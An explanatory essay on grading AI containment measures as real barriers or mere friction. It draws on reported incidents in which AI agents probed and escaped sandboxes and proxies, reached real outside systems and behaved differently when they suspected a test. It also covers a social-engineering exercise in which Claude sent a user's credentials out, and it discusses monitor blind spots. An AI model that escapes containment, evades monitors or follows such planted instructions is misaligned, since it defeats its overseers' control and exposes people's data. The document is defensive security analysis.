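# Grading AI containment measures: how to tell a real barrier from mere friction

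## What containment measures are, and what separates a barrier from friction

AI containment is the practice of restricting what an AI system can reach or do, regardless of what the system is trying to do. Containment measures include sealed computing environments, limits on network traffic, permission checks and monitors that watch for forbidden actions. They range from measures that would stop only someone who was not trying very hard to measures that would stop a capable adversary who kept trying for months. Grading a measure means stating which adversary it stops, for how long, with what confidence and until what date. The adversary may be the contained model itself or a person acting through it.

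Most of the systems that need containing are AI agents. A language model on its own only produces text. An agent is a model connected to tools. The model writes a command, a surrounding program runs it and returns the result, and the model writes the next command. This loop can run for hours with nobody watching. In the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Joint guidance on the careful adoption of agentic artificial intelligence services*, six cyber agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States similarly describe agents as systems that reason, plan, make decisions and take actions without human intervention.

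A software company might give a coding agent a copy of the company's code and ask it to fix a bug. The agent has to read and edit files, download software packages and run tests. If it does this on an employee's laptop, it can reach whatever the laptop can reach, including saved passwords and customer data. So the company puts the agent in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment that limits the files, tools and networks a program can reach. The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests AI models, also uses sandboxes in its tests. According to *Sandboxing*, a page in the documentation for UK AISI's testing software, tools that run shell commands or Python code, for example, very often need a dedicated environment.

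### The main kinds of measure

Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* sorts the dangers by where they start. A user may direct the agent to do harm, the model may take a harmful action nobody asked for, or an outsider may plant instructions in something the agent reads. The second can happen without any ill will from the model, and Anthropic has seen Claude models escape a sandbox "helpfully" to finish a task. A good containment measure works the same way in all three cases.

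The most basic measure is isolation. Its lighter form is the container, a group of programs that the operating system isolates from everything else on the machine. Containers normally share the host machine's kernel, the core program that controls memory and hardware, so a flaw in the kernel can break this isolation. A virtual machine imitates a whole computer in software and has its own kernel, and a program called a hypervisor keeps it separate from the host. Anthropic uses both. In the company's chat product, Claude runs code in a container whose files last for one session. Claude Cowork, a desktop product for office work, runs code in a virtual machine that can access the folder the user has picked and very little else.

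UK AISI classifies isolation along three axes: tooling (which tools the model has, and whether it can execute code), host (whether it can escape to or damage the machine underneath) and network (which external systems it can interact with). Separating the axes is useful because a sandbox can be strong on one and offer no protection on another. For example, a coding agent in a flawless virtual machine with an ordinary internet connection cannot access files on the host laptop, but it can send the company's source code to an outside server.

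Egress control deals with that gap. It is a rule, enforced outside the sandbox, on which outside destinations the agent may contact. Usually the rule is an allowlist. For example, a coding agent may be allowed to reach only the site that hosts software packages. Allowlists can permit more than they appear to. An outside party showed Anthropic that files could leave Cowork through an approved destination, Anthropic's own service. The sandbox had worked as designed, and the hypervisor and other standard components had not failed. The failure was in filtering software that Anthropic had written itself. Anthropic now treats each entry on an allowlist as permission to use everything the destination can do, rather than just permission to contact it.

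Withholding credentials is simpler, because passwords and access keys that never enter the sandbox can't leak from it. Cowork keeps the user's credentials on the host and gives the virtual machine a token with narrow rights. The token lasts for one session and can be revoked without affecting the user's own login. For the coding agent, the equivalent is a token that can read one code repository but can't publish to customers.

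Human approval means that a person must authorize an agent's action before the agent takes it. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, launched with this as its main defense. It could read files freely but had to ask before it wrote a file, ran a command or used the network. Users approved about 93% of the requests. That rate is weak evidence of carelessness, because most of what a coding agent asks to do is harmless and a careful reviewer would also approve most of it. Anthropic reported stronger evidence, observing that people paid less attention to each request the more of them they saw, and that this fatigue appeared within weeks. The company then added a sandbox that denies network access by default and lets the agent write only inside its workspace, and permission requests fell by 84%.

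Automated monitoring gives the same job to software. In Claude Code's "auto mode", a classifier, a model trained to sort actions into acceptable and risky, decides which commands may run. It blocks about 0.4% of harmless commands and misses about 17% of "overeager" actions, those in which the agent goes further than it should to finish its task. An adversary who studied the classifier's blind spots might evade it much more often. Monitoring can also conflict with isolation. Companies that evaluated Cowork found that their security software could not see inside the virtual machine, because the isolation that contained Claude also blocked the software. So far, Anthropic lets administrators collect logs afterwards, which it concedes is not the same as live monitoring.

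### What an agent can do and what it tends to do

Developers can also keep an agent from doing harm by changing the agent itself. They train the model to refuse harmful requests and write standing instructions that tell it to leave certain files alone. Anthropic says that because models are probabilistic, such methods shape what an agent "tends to do", while sandboxes, virtual machines and egress controls limit what it can do. Instructing the coding agent never to open the password file makes it less likely to do so. If the file is not there, the agent cannot open it, even if someone tricks the model or a new version behaves differently.

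In an internal exercise at Anthropic in February 2026, a researcher deceived an employee into giving Claude Code instructions that looked like routine work but included sending the employee's credentials to an outside address. The researcher ran the instructions 25 times, and Claude sent the credentials in 24 of them. Nothing was obviously wrong with the model's disposition, since its own user had asked for the action, and Anthropic's engineers remark that a human contractor given the same instructions would have done the same. They conclude that only the environment could have prevented this, by blocking the outgoing message or keeping the credentials out of Claude's reach.

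Human approval and automated monitoring do not fit clearly on either side of this line. Anthropic uses "containment" only for access boundaries and treats approval as a form of supervision, but the wider sense is more useful for grading. An approval step does restrict what the agent can do, since the command will not run without approval, but the restriction is only as reliable as the person or classifier that gives it. Training and instructions can make an attempt less likely without limiting what the agent can do, so a grader judging the strength of a sandbox has to ask what happens once an attempt is under way.

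### Barrier and friction

A barrier is a measure that a specified adversary cannot get past with the time, skill and attempts the grader assumes it has. Friction is a measure that makes getting past slower or more tedious, but still possible with enough effort.

Suppose an office wants to keep people out of a storeroom. It could require a form that takes an hour to fill in and that a clerk always approves, or it could fit a door to which no key exists. Either would turn away someone who was only curious, so after a quiet month the office might well count no intruders in both cases and conclude that the form was as good as the door. But someone determined to get in would spend an hour on the form and walk through, whereas no amount of time spent trying keys would open the door.

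The coding agent's sandbox can contain both barriers and friction. If the company leaves a production password in an obscure folder among forty thousand files, a person might never find it, but the agent can search every file in seconds, so hiding the password is only friction. Keeping the password out of the sandbox entirely is a barrier, because the agent can't find it there however long it searches.

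In April 2026, Anthropic's *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) warned that defenses which make an attack tedious rather than impossible might need reexamining, and that those relying mainly on friction "may become considerably weaker against model-assisted adversaries". The paper reported on tests of Claude Mythos Preview, a model with such strong hacking abilities that Anthropic at first released it only to selected partners. Tedium had protected systems because human attackers get bored, have other things to do and must be paid for their time. According to the paper, language models run at large scale work through the tedious steps quickly.

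Three days later, Anthropic's *Preparing your security program for AI-accelerated offense* (2026) dropped the hedge and stated that friction-based measures "are much less effective" against an adversary of this kind. Its examples are ordinary office security measures: limits on how often someone may try, extra machines to pass through on the way to a target, services moved to unusual network addresses, and login codes sent by text message. Anthropic prefers controls that hold against an attacker with "unlimited patience", such as credentials tied to a physical device, access tokens that expire, and having no network path at all instead of an inconvenient one.

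The test results lend the warning some support. Carlini and colleagues report that Mythos Preview took hours to write working attacks that professional penetration testers, who are hired to break into systems, said would have taken them weeks. One elaborate attack on the Linux operating system took under a day and cost less than $2,000. Engineers with no security training left the model running overnight and found a complete attack in the morning. Most of this is direct evidence only about skilled work, but a model that cuts weeks of expert labor to hours very likely shortens tedious work too.

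Friction can still be useful, for example when a nuisance turns away nine careless users in ten. The blogger thezvi argues in *Levels of Friction* that changing the level of friction can change an activity in kind as well as in degree. If so, removing friction can make a rare kind of attack routine, which is roughly what Anthropic fears.

Whether a measure counts as a barrier depends on the adversary. The keyless door stops a visitor who has plenty of time but not one who has a saw. Anthropic's engineers describe six isolation mechanisms in Cowork's virtual machine. Two of them work from outside the machine's own kernel and would still hold if an agent gained full administrator rights inside it. The other four depend on that kernel, so they may stop an agent with an ordinary user's rights but fail against one that has become administrator.

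The difference between a barrier and friction is also a matter of degree. A limit of ten guesses a minute is friction when it protects a four-digit code, because someone can try all 10,000 possibilities in less than 17 hours. The same limit is a barrier for any practical purpose when it protects a random twelve-digit code, because trying them all would take about 190,000 years, provided that the limit applies to all guessers together.

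Even measures that experts call hard barriers can be bypassed. Carlini and colleagues class as a hard barrier a defense that randomizes where the Linux kernel sits in memory. They also report nearly a dozen attacks in which Mythos Preview gained full control of a Linux system, at least one of which bypassed that defense. They still recommend it, with good reason, because bypassing it required a discovery, and more hours of work don't guarantee a discovery the way they guarantee finishing a routine task. When the model tried to attack Linux remotely, several thousand scans found flaws but produced no working attack, because the system's layered defenses held. The model also found a flaw in a program that isolates virtual machines from their host, but couldn't turn it into a working attack. These results are for one model in April 2026, and a stronger one might do better.

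Grading became urgent over the following summer, when three laboratories disclosed that models under test had reached real outside systems. OpenAI's models got past their isolation and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models (OpenAI, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead*, 2026). Claude models gained access to the systems of three organizations (Anthropic, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, 2026). Meta then announced that one of its models had hacked another company (Reuters, *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing*, 2026). At OpenAI and Anthropic, the people running the tests had believed the models could not reach the internet.

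## Stating what the measure must stop, and whom

Before the tests in which models reached real outside systems, anyone who asked whether the tests were safe to run would probably have been told that the models were sandboxed. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) adds a fourth incident to the three the company had already disclosed. In all four, Claude was working on a hacking exercise and had been told it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left it on the open internet. One attempt to load a public web page from inside the environment would have exposed the mistake.

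A grader needs a claim that a specific event would prove false. One successful web request would disprove "no internet access", but "the agent is sandboxed" is harder to disprove because a container with an open network connection is still a kind of sandbox. A testable claim usually takes the form "this adversary, with this knowledge, this much time and this many attempts, will not reach this asset." There is a common mistake in specifying each of these details, and it tends to make the measure look stronger than it is.

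### The running example

The coding agent that fixes the software company's bugs works in a container and has shell access, so it can run any command an ordinary user could type. The container holds a copy of the company's source code and some invented test data. Its only permitted network path is through a proxy, a program on another machine that forwards requests to a software package site and blocks all others. The program that calls the model and passes the model's commands to the container runs outside it, so the container needs no other network path.

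A developer must approve any command the company classes as risky, such as deleting a directory, before the agent can run it. An automated monitor reads every command and raises an alarm if one looks wrong. The passwords and keys for production (the live systems that serve customers) never enter the container.

The company's head of security could truthfully call this agent sandboxed, but a grader would learn almost nothing from that about whether the customer database is safe.

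### The asset

People often name the barrier when they should name the assets it protects. "The agent cannot leave the container" is a checkable claim, but it doesn't guarantee the safety of the customer database and the source code, which are what the company cares about. The source code is already in the container with the agent, which could send it out without leaving the container if the proxy let it through. Files left Anthropic's Cowork in much this way.

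The claim should also specify which action the measure must stop. Reading a database, changing it and deleting it are different harms, and a measure may stop one but allow another. The coding agent also has a legitimate route to production, because the company eventually ships the agent's bug fixes. A container cannot prevent harm done through code that a developer has accepted, so the claim should either explicitly exclude that route or include code review among the measures being tested.

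### The adversary

"Hackers" is too vague a description of whom a measure must stop, since it could mean a bored teenager or an intelligence service. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the research organization RAND, is the best-known attempt to be more specific. It covers the theft of a model's weights, which are the numbers the model learns in training and are needed to run a copy. The report sorts attacking operations into five classes by their resources and abilities, with each class able to do everything the class below can. It then defines five security levels, each describing the security needed to stop the matching class.

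| Security level | Attackers it should stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professional criminals looking for easy targets |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates and insiders |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions, such as state intelligence services |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable of those institutions |

To decide which defenses belong at which level, RAND interviewed 32 experts and listed 38 ways of stealing weights, from exploiting out-of-date software to bribery and armed break-ins. With the experts' help, it scored from 1 to 5 how feasible each attack was for each class of attacker. It then put the defenses against each attack in the lowest level whose attackers could feasibly carry it out. Eight of the 38 attacks were probably out of reach for the first three classes but feasible for the fourth or fifth, so a company worried only about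 crime syndicates can leave out the defenses against those eight.

The scores are rough averages of opinion, and the experts agreed much less about state attackers than about weaker ones. Even so, "this system meets SL3" is a much better claim than "this system is secure", because it specifies an adversary and can turn out to be wrong. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, which applies the same five classes to the know-how behind AI models, calls its framework "conditional rather than prescriptive". It sets out the protection a company would probably need against a given adversary, but leaves the company to decide which adversary to plan for. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a 2026 attempt to turn the top level into detailed requirements, claims only that such a system "could plausibly thwart" the strongest attackers.

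RAND also warns that the title of each class is only an example of who might fall into it, and that the definition underneath takes precedence. The same advice applies to containment claims, where "the model" is only a title. A definition would give the model's version, its tools, its permissions inside the container, and whether the safeguards that ship with the product are switched on.

### When the adversary is already inside

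Some of RAND's method applies directly to a contained model. A grader can still describe adversaries of increasing ability, identify the attacks each could carry out, and match defenses to those attacks. RAND's experts also agreed that insiders are a serious risk, and an agent with a shell and a copy of the source code resembles an insider more than an outside attacker.

RAND's levels do not carry over to a coding agent. RAND's hypothetical victim is an average technology company that the attacker must get into, and much of the list consists of ways to do so, but the coding agent starts inside, with permission. Theft of model weights is also easier to notice than theft of a production password, because the weights take up terabytes and the password fits in a single line of text. An SL3 rating for a company's weights is therefore weak evidence of whether its coding agent could send out a password.

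By using a single scale, RAND also assumes that an attacker's resources rise together, so that the operation with the best experts has the most money, people and equipment. A model can have an expert's skill and no money. It may forget everything when a session ends, while the company may be running a hundred copies of it. Filling in skill, money and access separately is safer than deciding whether the agent is a class 3 attacker.

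Willingness is a less obvious difference. RAND's feasibility scores reflect whether the attacker would be willing to go ahead, given the cost and risk. Criminals, for example, may hold back for fear of prison. Nobody knows how to account for a model's willingness in a comparable way, so it seems better to leave it out of the score and study it separately.

The coding agent needs a second claim, covering an outsider who plants instructions in something the agent reads. The outsider may be less skilled than the model but can act both inside and outside the containment, for instance by publishing a package on the site that the proxy allows. A measure that stops the model alone may not stop the two together.

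### Time and attempts

Graders should record how long the adversary will have, but they tend to record how long the test lasted. The cryptographer Matthew Green describes the OpenAI case in *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?* (2026). The agents' only permitted way out was a proxy, as in the running example. They began probing for a route to the internet around April 2026 and had found one by late May. The proxy would probably have passed a two-week test in April, and that result would have been accurate for an adversary who had only two weeks.

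The time counted should also run until somebody stops the adversary, even if somebody notices it earlier. According to Green, an internal team at OpenAI saw in late May that one of the agents was using an unsanctioned message board, and did nothing about it. The security team acted on July 4 and 5, after the agents' traffic had crashed the proxy.

The usual mistake is to consider only one attempt. RAND's scores describe a single operation, and RAND notes that when many operations are likely, the chance that at least one succeeds is higher. If twenty developers each start five sessions a day with the coding agent, the company runs 100 sessions a day, or about 2,000 in a month of twenty working days. Those sessions are not separate adversaries if one can leave notes for the next. The OpenAI agents pooled what they found and divided up the work.

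A large number of past runs can't fill this blank either. Anthropic's first search for incidents covered 141,006 runs and found three. btw.media warns against turning this into a failure rate, because the runs differed in model, task, configuration and date. A fourth incident also turned up in transcripts that the first search had missed.

### What the adversary knows

In 1883 Auguste Kerckhoffs published six requirements for military ciphers. The second, which is still in use, is that only the key should have to stay secret. In the translation in *Kerckhoffs' Principle*, a page at Tel Aviv University, the method must not need to be secret, and "having it fall into the enemy's hands should not cause problems". The mathematician Claude Shannon later shortened this to "The enemy knows the system."

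Many people use a method, and some of them change sides or lose their equipment, so the enemy eventually learns how it works. An army can replace a leaked key in an afternoon, but it has to rebuild the whole system if the method leaks.

For the coding agent, the keys are the production credentials and the login developers use to approve commands. Everything else is method, which the grader should assume the adversary knows. This includes the container software, the proxy's list of destinations, the rules for what counts as risky, and how the monitor works. Much of this may be public. Anthropic, for example, has released the code of Claude Code's sandbox so that outsiders can audit it, and a model may well have been trained on the documentation of common sandbox software.

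A model can also gather information about its environment. In UK AISI's *What can sandboxed AI agents learn about their evaluation environments?*, researchers put OpenClaw, an open-source agent, in one of the institute's sandboxes. They blocked all outside network access except for internal proxies that connected it to language models, and told it to find out as much as it could about how and why it was there. The agent identified the institute by name, the full name of the employee running the agent, the cloud provider, the hardware, and how the institute routes and authenticates requests to its models. It also found the names of more than a thousand models that the institute had adapted for research, and used them to reconstruct an accurate timeline of the institute's research themes.

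After each round the researchers tried to harden the sandbox, and the agent repeatedly found other ways to recover the same information. The test covered one agent in one institute's environment, and the agent had been told to investigate, so the result is evidence of what an agent can learn, not of what it would look for without being told. Evidence of what an agent can learn is the right kind for filling in the knowledge blank. Since the people who built this sandbox could not hide their employer's name from the agent inside it, a grader should not assume that a contained agent is ignorant of the proxy.

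Monitors are a harder case because they work better when the adversary doesn't know what they miss. The company can reasonably keep its monitor's rules private, which will probably slow some adversaries down. But a grade that depends on that secrecy becomes wrong when the rules leak, and the company may not find out about the leak for months.

### Whether it can get out, and whether it will try

So far we have assumed an adversary that will try to get past the measure, but a contained model may not try. Whether it can get out and whether it will try need different tests, and it is easy to mistake a good result on one for a good result on the other.

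UK AISI's SandboxEscapeBench tests whether an agent can break out of a container. Each container runs inside a hardened virtual machine so that a successful escape does no damage. Anthropic built Siren to test whether a model chooses to leave a sandbox when it can. In *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren*, O'Rahilly and Kaviani (2026) give a model a routine task in a sandbox they have deliberately weakened, and leave something outside it that would help finish the task.

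*Anthropic's Siren Test Catches Claude Slipping Out of Its Sandbox* (Faisal, 2026) describes 26 weakened sandboxes, including containers and virtual machines, baited with a password, a file or a service that resembles the internet. Nobody tells the model that it may leave, but the instructions may add pressure, such as a deadline or a warning about the consequences of failure. Anthropic combined these into more than 1,700 fixed scenarios and ran six Claude models through them without the safeguards that ship with its products. *Anthropic 推出 Siren 蜜罐系统* (杨, 2026), a report on the Chinese news site DoNews, adds that the weakened sandboxes all sat inside a properly hardened one.

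Anthropic counted three things separately: reaching or trying to reach outside the sandbox, using what was there, and "misaligned use", which means using it in a way that no reasonable reading of the task allowed. The four newest models reached outside in 21% to 32% of scenarios, but their rate of misaligned use was 0.6% to 1.6%, or roughly 10 to 27 of 1,700 scenarios. An older model, Claude Mythos 5, had a rate of 25.8%. *Anthropic a tendu 1 700 pièges à Claude pour voir s'il s'échappe* (Loupia, 2026) reports the same figure. Anthropic is not sure why the newer models do better, though 杨 writes that its researchers think training models to respect boundaries may have helped.

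The 21% to 32% figure is more important for grading containment, because a barrier has failed once the agent gets through it, even if the agent behaves well afterward.

Each model reached outside its sandbox 68% to 96% less often when Anthropic told it what kind of sandbox it was in and listed six rules about the sandbox's limits, including one to stop and say so if the task needed something it had not been given. Faisal also reports that removing text that gave the model broad authority over its machine, or that told it to search thoroughly, lowered the rate by 23 to 26 percentage points in five of the six models, while removing the deadlines and warnings changed it by at most 6 points. A company that writes "you have full control of this machine" in its agent's instructions may therefore be causing some of the behavior it is worried about.

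Anthropic also gave the models a tool for reporting weaknesses in the sandbox and had Claude Code's auto mode check commands before they ran. With the rules, the tool and auto mode together, the models reached outside the sandbox in 0% to 3.7% of scenarios.

Siren can't support Faisal's conclusion that clear rules "do more than any wall", because every wall in it had a hole that Anthropic had put there. According to 杨's report, Anthropic itself says that these steps do not replace configuring and patching the sandbox properly, and that the rates do not predict how often models escape in ordinary use. Still, stating the rules takes almost no effort and reveals only what the grader already assumes the adversary knows. The company should add them to its agent's instructions and leave the container's grade unchanged.

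A bigger problem is that the models may have guessed they were being tested. Anthropic itself cautions that the newer models may be more careful for this reason, according to *When an agent can escape*, a blog post about Siren (claudenews, 2026). Such suspicion is common in other tests too. In Anthropic's general behavior audits of Claude Mythos 5.2, researchers used interpretability tools to look inside the model, and a judge scored each transcript for signs that the model treated the situation as a test and let this shape a real choice. Strong signs appeared in 43% of transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three other recent models. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how much this changes the model's behavior, or in which direction.

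A model that suspects it is being tested may behave better because it expects someone to be watching, or worse because it assumes nothing in a test is real. The four incidents at Anthropic fit the second possibility, since Claude had been told it was in a simulation while it was breaking into real systems. Removing every clue from the environment may not help, because UK AISI points out that an emptied environment can itself suggest a test.

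Evidence from outside a honeypot is scarce and biased in its own way. Willison (2026) quotes UK AISI's report on a July 2026 incident in which agents taking part in its hacking tests had access to the live internet. Across 122 attempts at two challenges, the institute found 19 instances of unsanctioned action on the live internet, although nobody had set out bait. But the agents were doing a hacking task with their safety filters off, which is very different from fixing bugs. It would be a mistake to apply that rate, or Siren's, to the coding agent.

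### Should good behavior raise the grade?

There is a reasonable case for considering a model's good behavior when grading a containment measure. A company deciding whether to run an agent wants to know how likely harm is, which depends on how often the agent tries to cause it as well as how often it would succeed. If careful testing shows that one model tries a twentieth as often as another, ignoring that difference discards useful information. Anthropic's regular risk reports consider the properties of its models and its safeguards together. Its *Sabotage Risk Report* for Claude Opus 4.6 includes an assessment of the model's alignment among the main claims in its argument. The next claim is that the model could not have undermined that assessment, and the discussion of it covers whether the model could tell that it was being tested. Anyone who wants credit for a model's good behavior also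 has to argue for that second claim.

btw.media argues that capability, intent and containment have to be kept separate. It says the common defect in the incidents at Anthropic was that a test could gain access to outside systems without an independent system deciding whether the destination and the action were authorized. In one incident, Claude eventually concluded that it was in an account unrelated to the exercise and stopped. That was to the model's credit, but it had already got into a real application. Anthropic's engineers rate their model-level defenses highly, but they also say that such defenses will never be 100% effective and so "can't stand alone".

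The second view is better for a containment grade, though the first is right about the decision the grade informs. If good behavior raises the grade, the grade may well no longer hold when the company switches to a new model, or when an outsider tricks a well-behaved one, as happened in Anthropic's exercise with the employee's credentials. A grader can record the Siren results separately, with their date and uncertainties, and the company can weigh both when it decides whether to run the agent.

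### The claim in full

For the coding agent and the customer database, the claim could read:

> The coding agent, running the model version now in use and doing everything it can to get past its restrictions, will not read or change any record in the production database within one month and 2,000 sessions. It has an ordinary user's shell in the container, and its sessions can leave notes for one another. It knows how the container, the proxy, the approval rules and the monitor work. It starts with no production credentials. Developers approve commands as they normally do. This claim does not cover harm done through code that developers have reviewed and accepted.

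Reading a single record by any other route would disprove the claim. "Doing everything it can" covers both a model trying to escape for its own reasons and one trying only to finish its task, since the database is no safer from the second. The claim mentions developers because approval fatigue is part of a normal working day, so it can't assume that they check every command carefully before approving it.

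The source code needs a separate claim, with "will not send any part of the source code to an outside destination" in place of the words about the database. To reach the database, the agent would have to get out of the container or through the proxy, and would then probably need credentials it doesn't have. But the agent already has the source code, and if the monitor misses a command to send it out and a tired developer approves that command, the proxy may be the only barrier left. The same set-up could easily deserve a high grade for the database claim and a poor one for the source code claim.

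## Sorting measures into barriers, friction and reassurance

With the two claims written down, a grader can make a first sort at a desk, using only a description of each measure. This won't produce a grade, but it can rule out measures that could never stop the stated adversary, so that nobody spends a month testing them. It also shows which measures the claims depend on. Five questions do most of the work:

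- Who enforces the measure, and can the agent influence the enforcer?
- Does trying again help?
- Would unlimited patience defeat it?
- Does a permitted route lead to the same place?
- What would change if the company removed it?

### Asking the questions

An enforcer is easier to influence if it gets its information from the agent. A developer who approves a command reads text that the agent wrote, and so does the automated monitor. The proxy runs on another machine and checks only where a request is going, so a persuasive explanation has no effect on it.

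The grader should also find out who can grant exceptions. In Claude Code, a program outside the sandbox decides whether the sandbox applies to each command. Anthropic concedes that a persuasive planted instruction or a tired user's click can get this program to run a command unsandboxed. In the first version of Cowork, the whole agent ran inside the virtual machine, and nothing outside could grant exceptions. Anthropic later moved the loop that calls the model out of the virtual machine because Cowork was unusable whenever the machine failed to start, but the agent's code still runs inside. Enforcement can also start too late. Three flaws that outsiders reported in Claude Code let a project's code run before the user had said whether to trust the project.

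Trying again doesn't help against a fixed rule. If the proxy blocks a destination, it will block the thousandth request as well as the first, unless it has a flaw. A person or a classifier may give a different answer each time. In Anthropic's exercise with the deceived employee, the attack failed in one run out of 25, but that offers little reassurance because the researcher could have run the instructions again. On one benchmark, attackers who got 100 tries at misleading a Claude model succeeded about fifty times as often as those who got one.

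Patience matters even when the agent doesn't need luck, as when it searches every file it can read. It can also weaken a measure over time, because an agent that keeps asking for approval causes approval fatigue, even without meaning to. Experienced Claude Code users auto-approve actions about twice as often as new users. They also interrupt the agent more often, so they may have switched from checking each step to watching for trouble. Anthropic thinks oversight will get harder as agents write more ambitious commands.

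Approval would therefore count as friction even if users approved far fewer than 93% of requests. The 84% fall in requests after Anthropic added a sandbox mostly measures convenience. The security gain came from the sandbox's boundary, which would restrict an agent just as much if the number of requests had stayed the same. People may read the remaining requests more carefully, but the 84% figure doesn't measure that.

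Looking for permitted routes means listing everything an approved destination can do. When files left Cowork through Anthropic's own service, the filter checked where the request was going but not whose account would receive the files. Anthropic then added a second filter that passes only requests carrying the session's own token. The running example has a similar gap if the package site accepts uploads as well as downloads. Connectors, which link an agent to other software, need the same scrutiny. Cowork's local connectors run outside the virtual machine, so it does not limit what they do.

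To answer the removal question, the grader imagines the company deleting the measure and lists what the agent could then do that it couldn't do before. Suppose the company makes developers tick a box at the start of each session to confirm that the agent is sandboxed. Without the box, the agent could do exactly what it can do now, though the head of security might feel less comfortable. The grader should repeat the exercise with the other measures removed too, because removing one of two effective barriers appears to change nothing while the other still works.

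| Measure | Who enforces it | What could get past it | First sort |
|---|---|---|---|
| No production credentials in the container | Nobody has to, since there is nothing to take | Credentials from somewhere else | Barrier |
| Proxy | A separate machine | A flaw in the proxy, or anything the package site allows | Barrier, except for the package site |
| Container | The host's kernel, which the agent's programs use directly | A flaw in the kernel | Unsettled |
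| Developer approval | A person reading the agent's text | Retries, patience, or a harmful command not classed as risky | Friction |
| Automated monitor | A classifier reading the agent's text | Retries | Friction |
| Tick-box | Nobody | There is nothing to get past | Reassurance |

This sorting assumes each measure works as designed, which is a big assumption for the proxy. OpenAI's agents got through their proxy. Since the Cowork failure, Anthropic's engineers have advised being suspicious of custom components in general, because standard ones have survived years of attacks. If the company wrote its own proxy, the grader should probably test that first.

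### Measures that mainly reassure

The tick-box is an example of security theater, which the security writer Bruce Schneier defines in *In Praise of Security Theater* (2007) as security "primarily designed to make you feel more secure". His example is an electronic bracelet that a hospital puts on newborns, which sets off an alarm if a baby leaves the maternity ward. The United States had about 233 infant abductions in 22 years, or one for every 375,000 births, while one baby in 145 died in infancy. Schneier concludes that the bracelets mainly serve to calm the parents.

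Schneier had often attacked security theater as a waste, but in this essay he defends some of it. People who feel less safe than they are make bad decisions, and a cheap measure that reassures them can bring their sense of safety closer to the facts. He says much the same about tamper-resistant packaging on medicines and about the National Guard troops who stood in airports with unloaded guns after the September 11 attacks. He still thinks theater is usually a bad trade-off, and he continued to criticize it. Mother Jones (2009) quotes him on office guards who check that visitors have photo ID, although nobody has explained what this prevents.

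In that later quotation he defines theater more strictly, as measures that do nothing to improve security. The bracelets would probably not qualify, since an alarm on the door must make abduction at least a little harder. The stricter definition is better for grading because it depends on what a measure does, which a grader can investigate more easily than what its designers intended.

Glaskowsky (2008), in *Bruce Schneier's New View on Security Theater*, mostly welcomes Schneier's defense but reports a good objection from an audience member at one of Schneier's talks. If the real danger grows, people will still feel reassured and will underestimate the threat.

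This objection is much stronger for AI containment than for maternity wards. Schneier could defend the bracelets because he knew the abduction rate and knew that parents overestimated it. Nobody has a comparable rate for coding agents reaching production databases, and that rate may change with the next model. The person reassured by the measure often also decides what the agent may reach, so false comfort can lead them to grant it more access.

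### The airport tests

Airport screening is the most famous measure that people accuse of being theater. Fishel, Thomas and colleagues (2015), in *Undercover DHS Tests Find Security Failures at US Airports*, reported that undercover Department of Homeland Security testers got mock explosives or banned weapons through Transportation Security Administration (TSA) checkpoints at US airports in 67 of 70 tests. In one test, a screener patted down a tester after an alarm went off but missed the fake explosive taped to his back.

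In *TSA: Security Gaps*, the department's inspector general told Congress in November 2015 that the testers were auditors "without any special knowledge or training" (Roth, 2015). The TSA's head had said in 2013 that such testers were like "super terrorists", who knew the procedures well enough to do things that even the best real terrorists couldn't. That would have been a reasonable excuse, but it doesn't seem to apply to these auditors. The results were consistent across eight airports, and some layers of security were "simply missing".

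The TSA did somewhat better in a new round of tests in 2017. *TSA fails most tests in latest undercover operation at US airports* (Kerley and Cook, 2017) quotes a source who said a failure rate of 80% was "in the ballpark", while Fox News cites a CBS report of more than 70%. These figures don't establish that screening had improved, because the TSA classifies the results. The figures for both rounds come from leaks, and outsiders can't check whether the rounds used similar items or airports. Even the number of airports tested in 2015 is unclear, since Fishel and colleagues write of dozens. In 2019 a House committee was still considering whether the law should require the TSA's covert tests to produce statistically valid results, according to House Oversight Democrats' *Identifying, Resolving, and Preventing Vulnerabilities in TSA's Security Operations* (2019).

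Screeners had done better in the TSA's own tests. Zenko's *How Not to Red Team* describes a government audit which found that screeners performed better when local TSA staff ran the tests than when outside contractors did. Officials at seven of ten airports said it was hard to find testers the screeners wouldn't recognize.

These results are strong evidence that the checkpoint was not a barrier, even to untrained people, but it is better to call it friction than theater. The results only cover what happens once somebody has decided to bring a weapon. They leave out everyone who stayed home, or left their weapon there, because of the checkpoint. Without the checkpoint, anyone could board with a gun in plain sight. Roth, who called the test results "disappointing and troubling", also told Congress that there was no easy substitute for it.

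The TSA's ban on cigarette lighters is a clearer case of theater. The agency confiscated lighters for two years, until its head, Kip Hawley, dropped the ban in 2007 and called it "security theater." According to *Everything We Know About Security Is Wrong* (2007), he had noticed that other things passengers could carry would serve the same purpose.

Airports also let staff with the right badge bypass the checkpoint to enter secure areas. In 2015 Roth's office compared a list of more than 900,000 airport workers with a terrorism database and found 73 people with terrorism-related codes and active credentials. *Airport workers got security badges before TSA completed background checks, watchdog finds* (Newhouse, 2026) reports that in November 2026 auditors found a related problem at about 20 airports. Some workers had kept active badges for months despite notices that should have disqualified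 them, and could have bypassed even a perfect checkpoint.

### Why measures pile up

Once a company has a measure, someone will usually say that removing it would be dangerous. The Microsoft researcher Cormac Herley argues in *Unfalsifiability of security claims* (2016) that no observation can refute the claim that a measure is necessary for security. To refute it, someone would have to produce a system that is secure without the measure, but nobody can confirm that a system is secure. They can observe only that nothing bad has happened yet.

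By contrast, a single break-in refutes a claim that a measure is sufficient. Herley concludes that security advice can only "ratchet upward", because a new attack can justify adding a measure but no incident-free period, however long, can justify dropping one. He has used a six-character lowercase password at a large online retailer for fifteen years without incident, but this doesn't refute the advice against such passwords, since someone could still guess his tomorrow.

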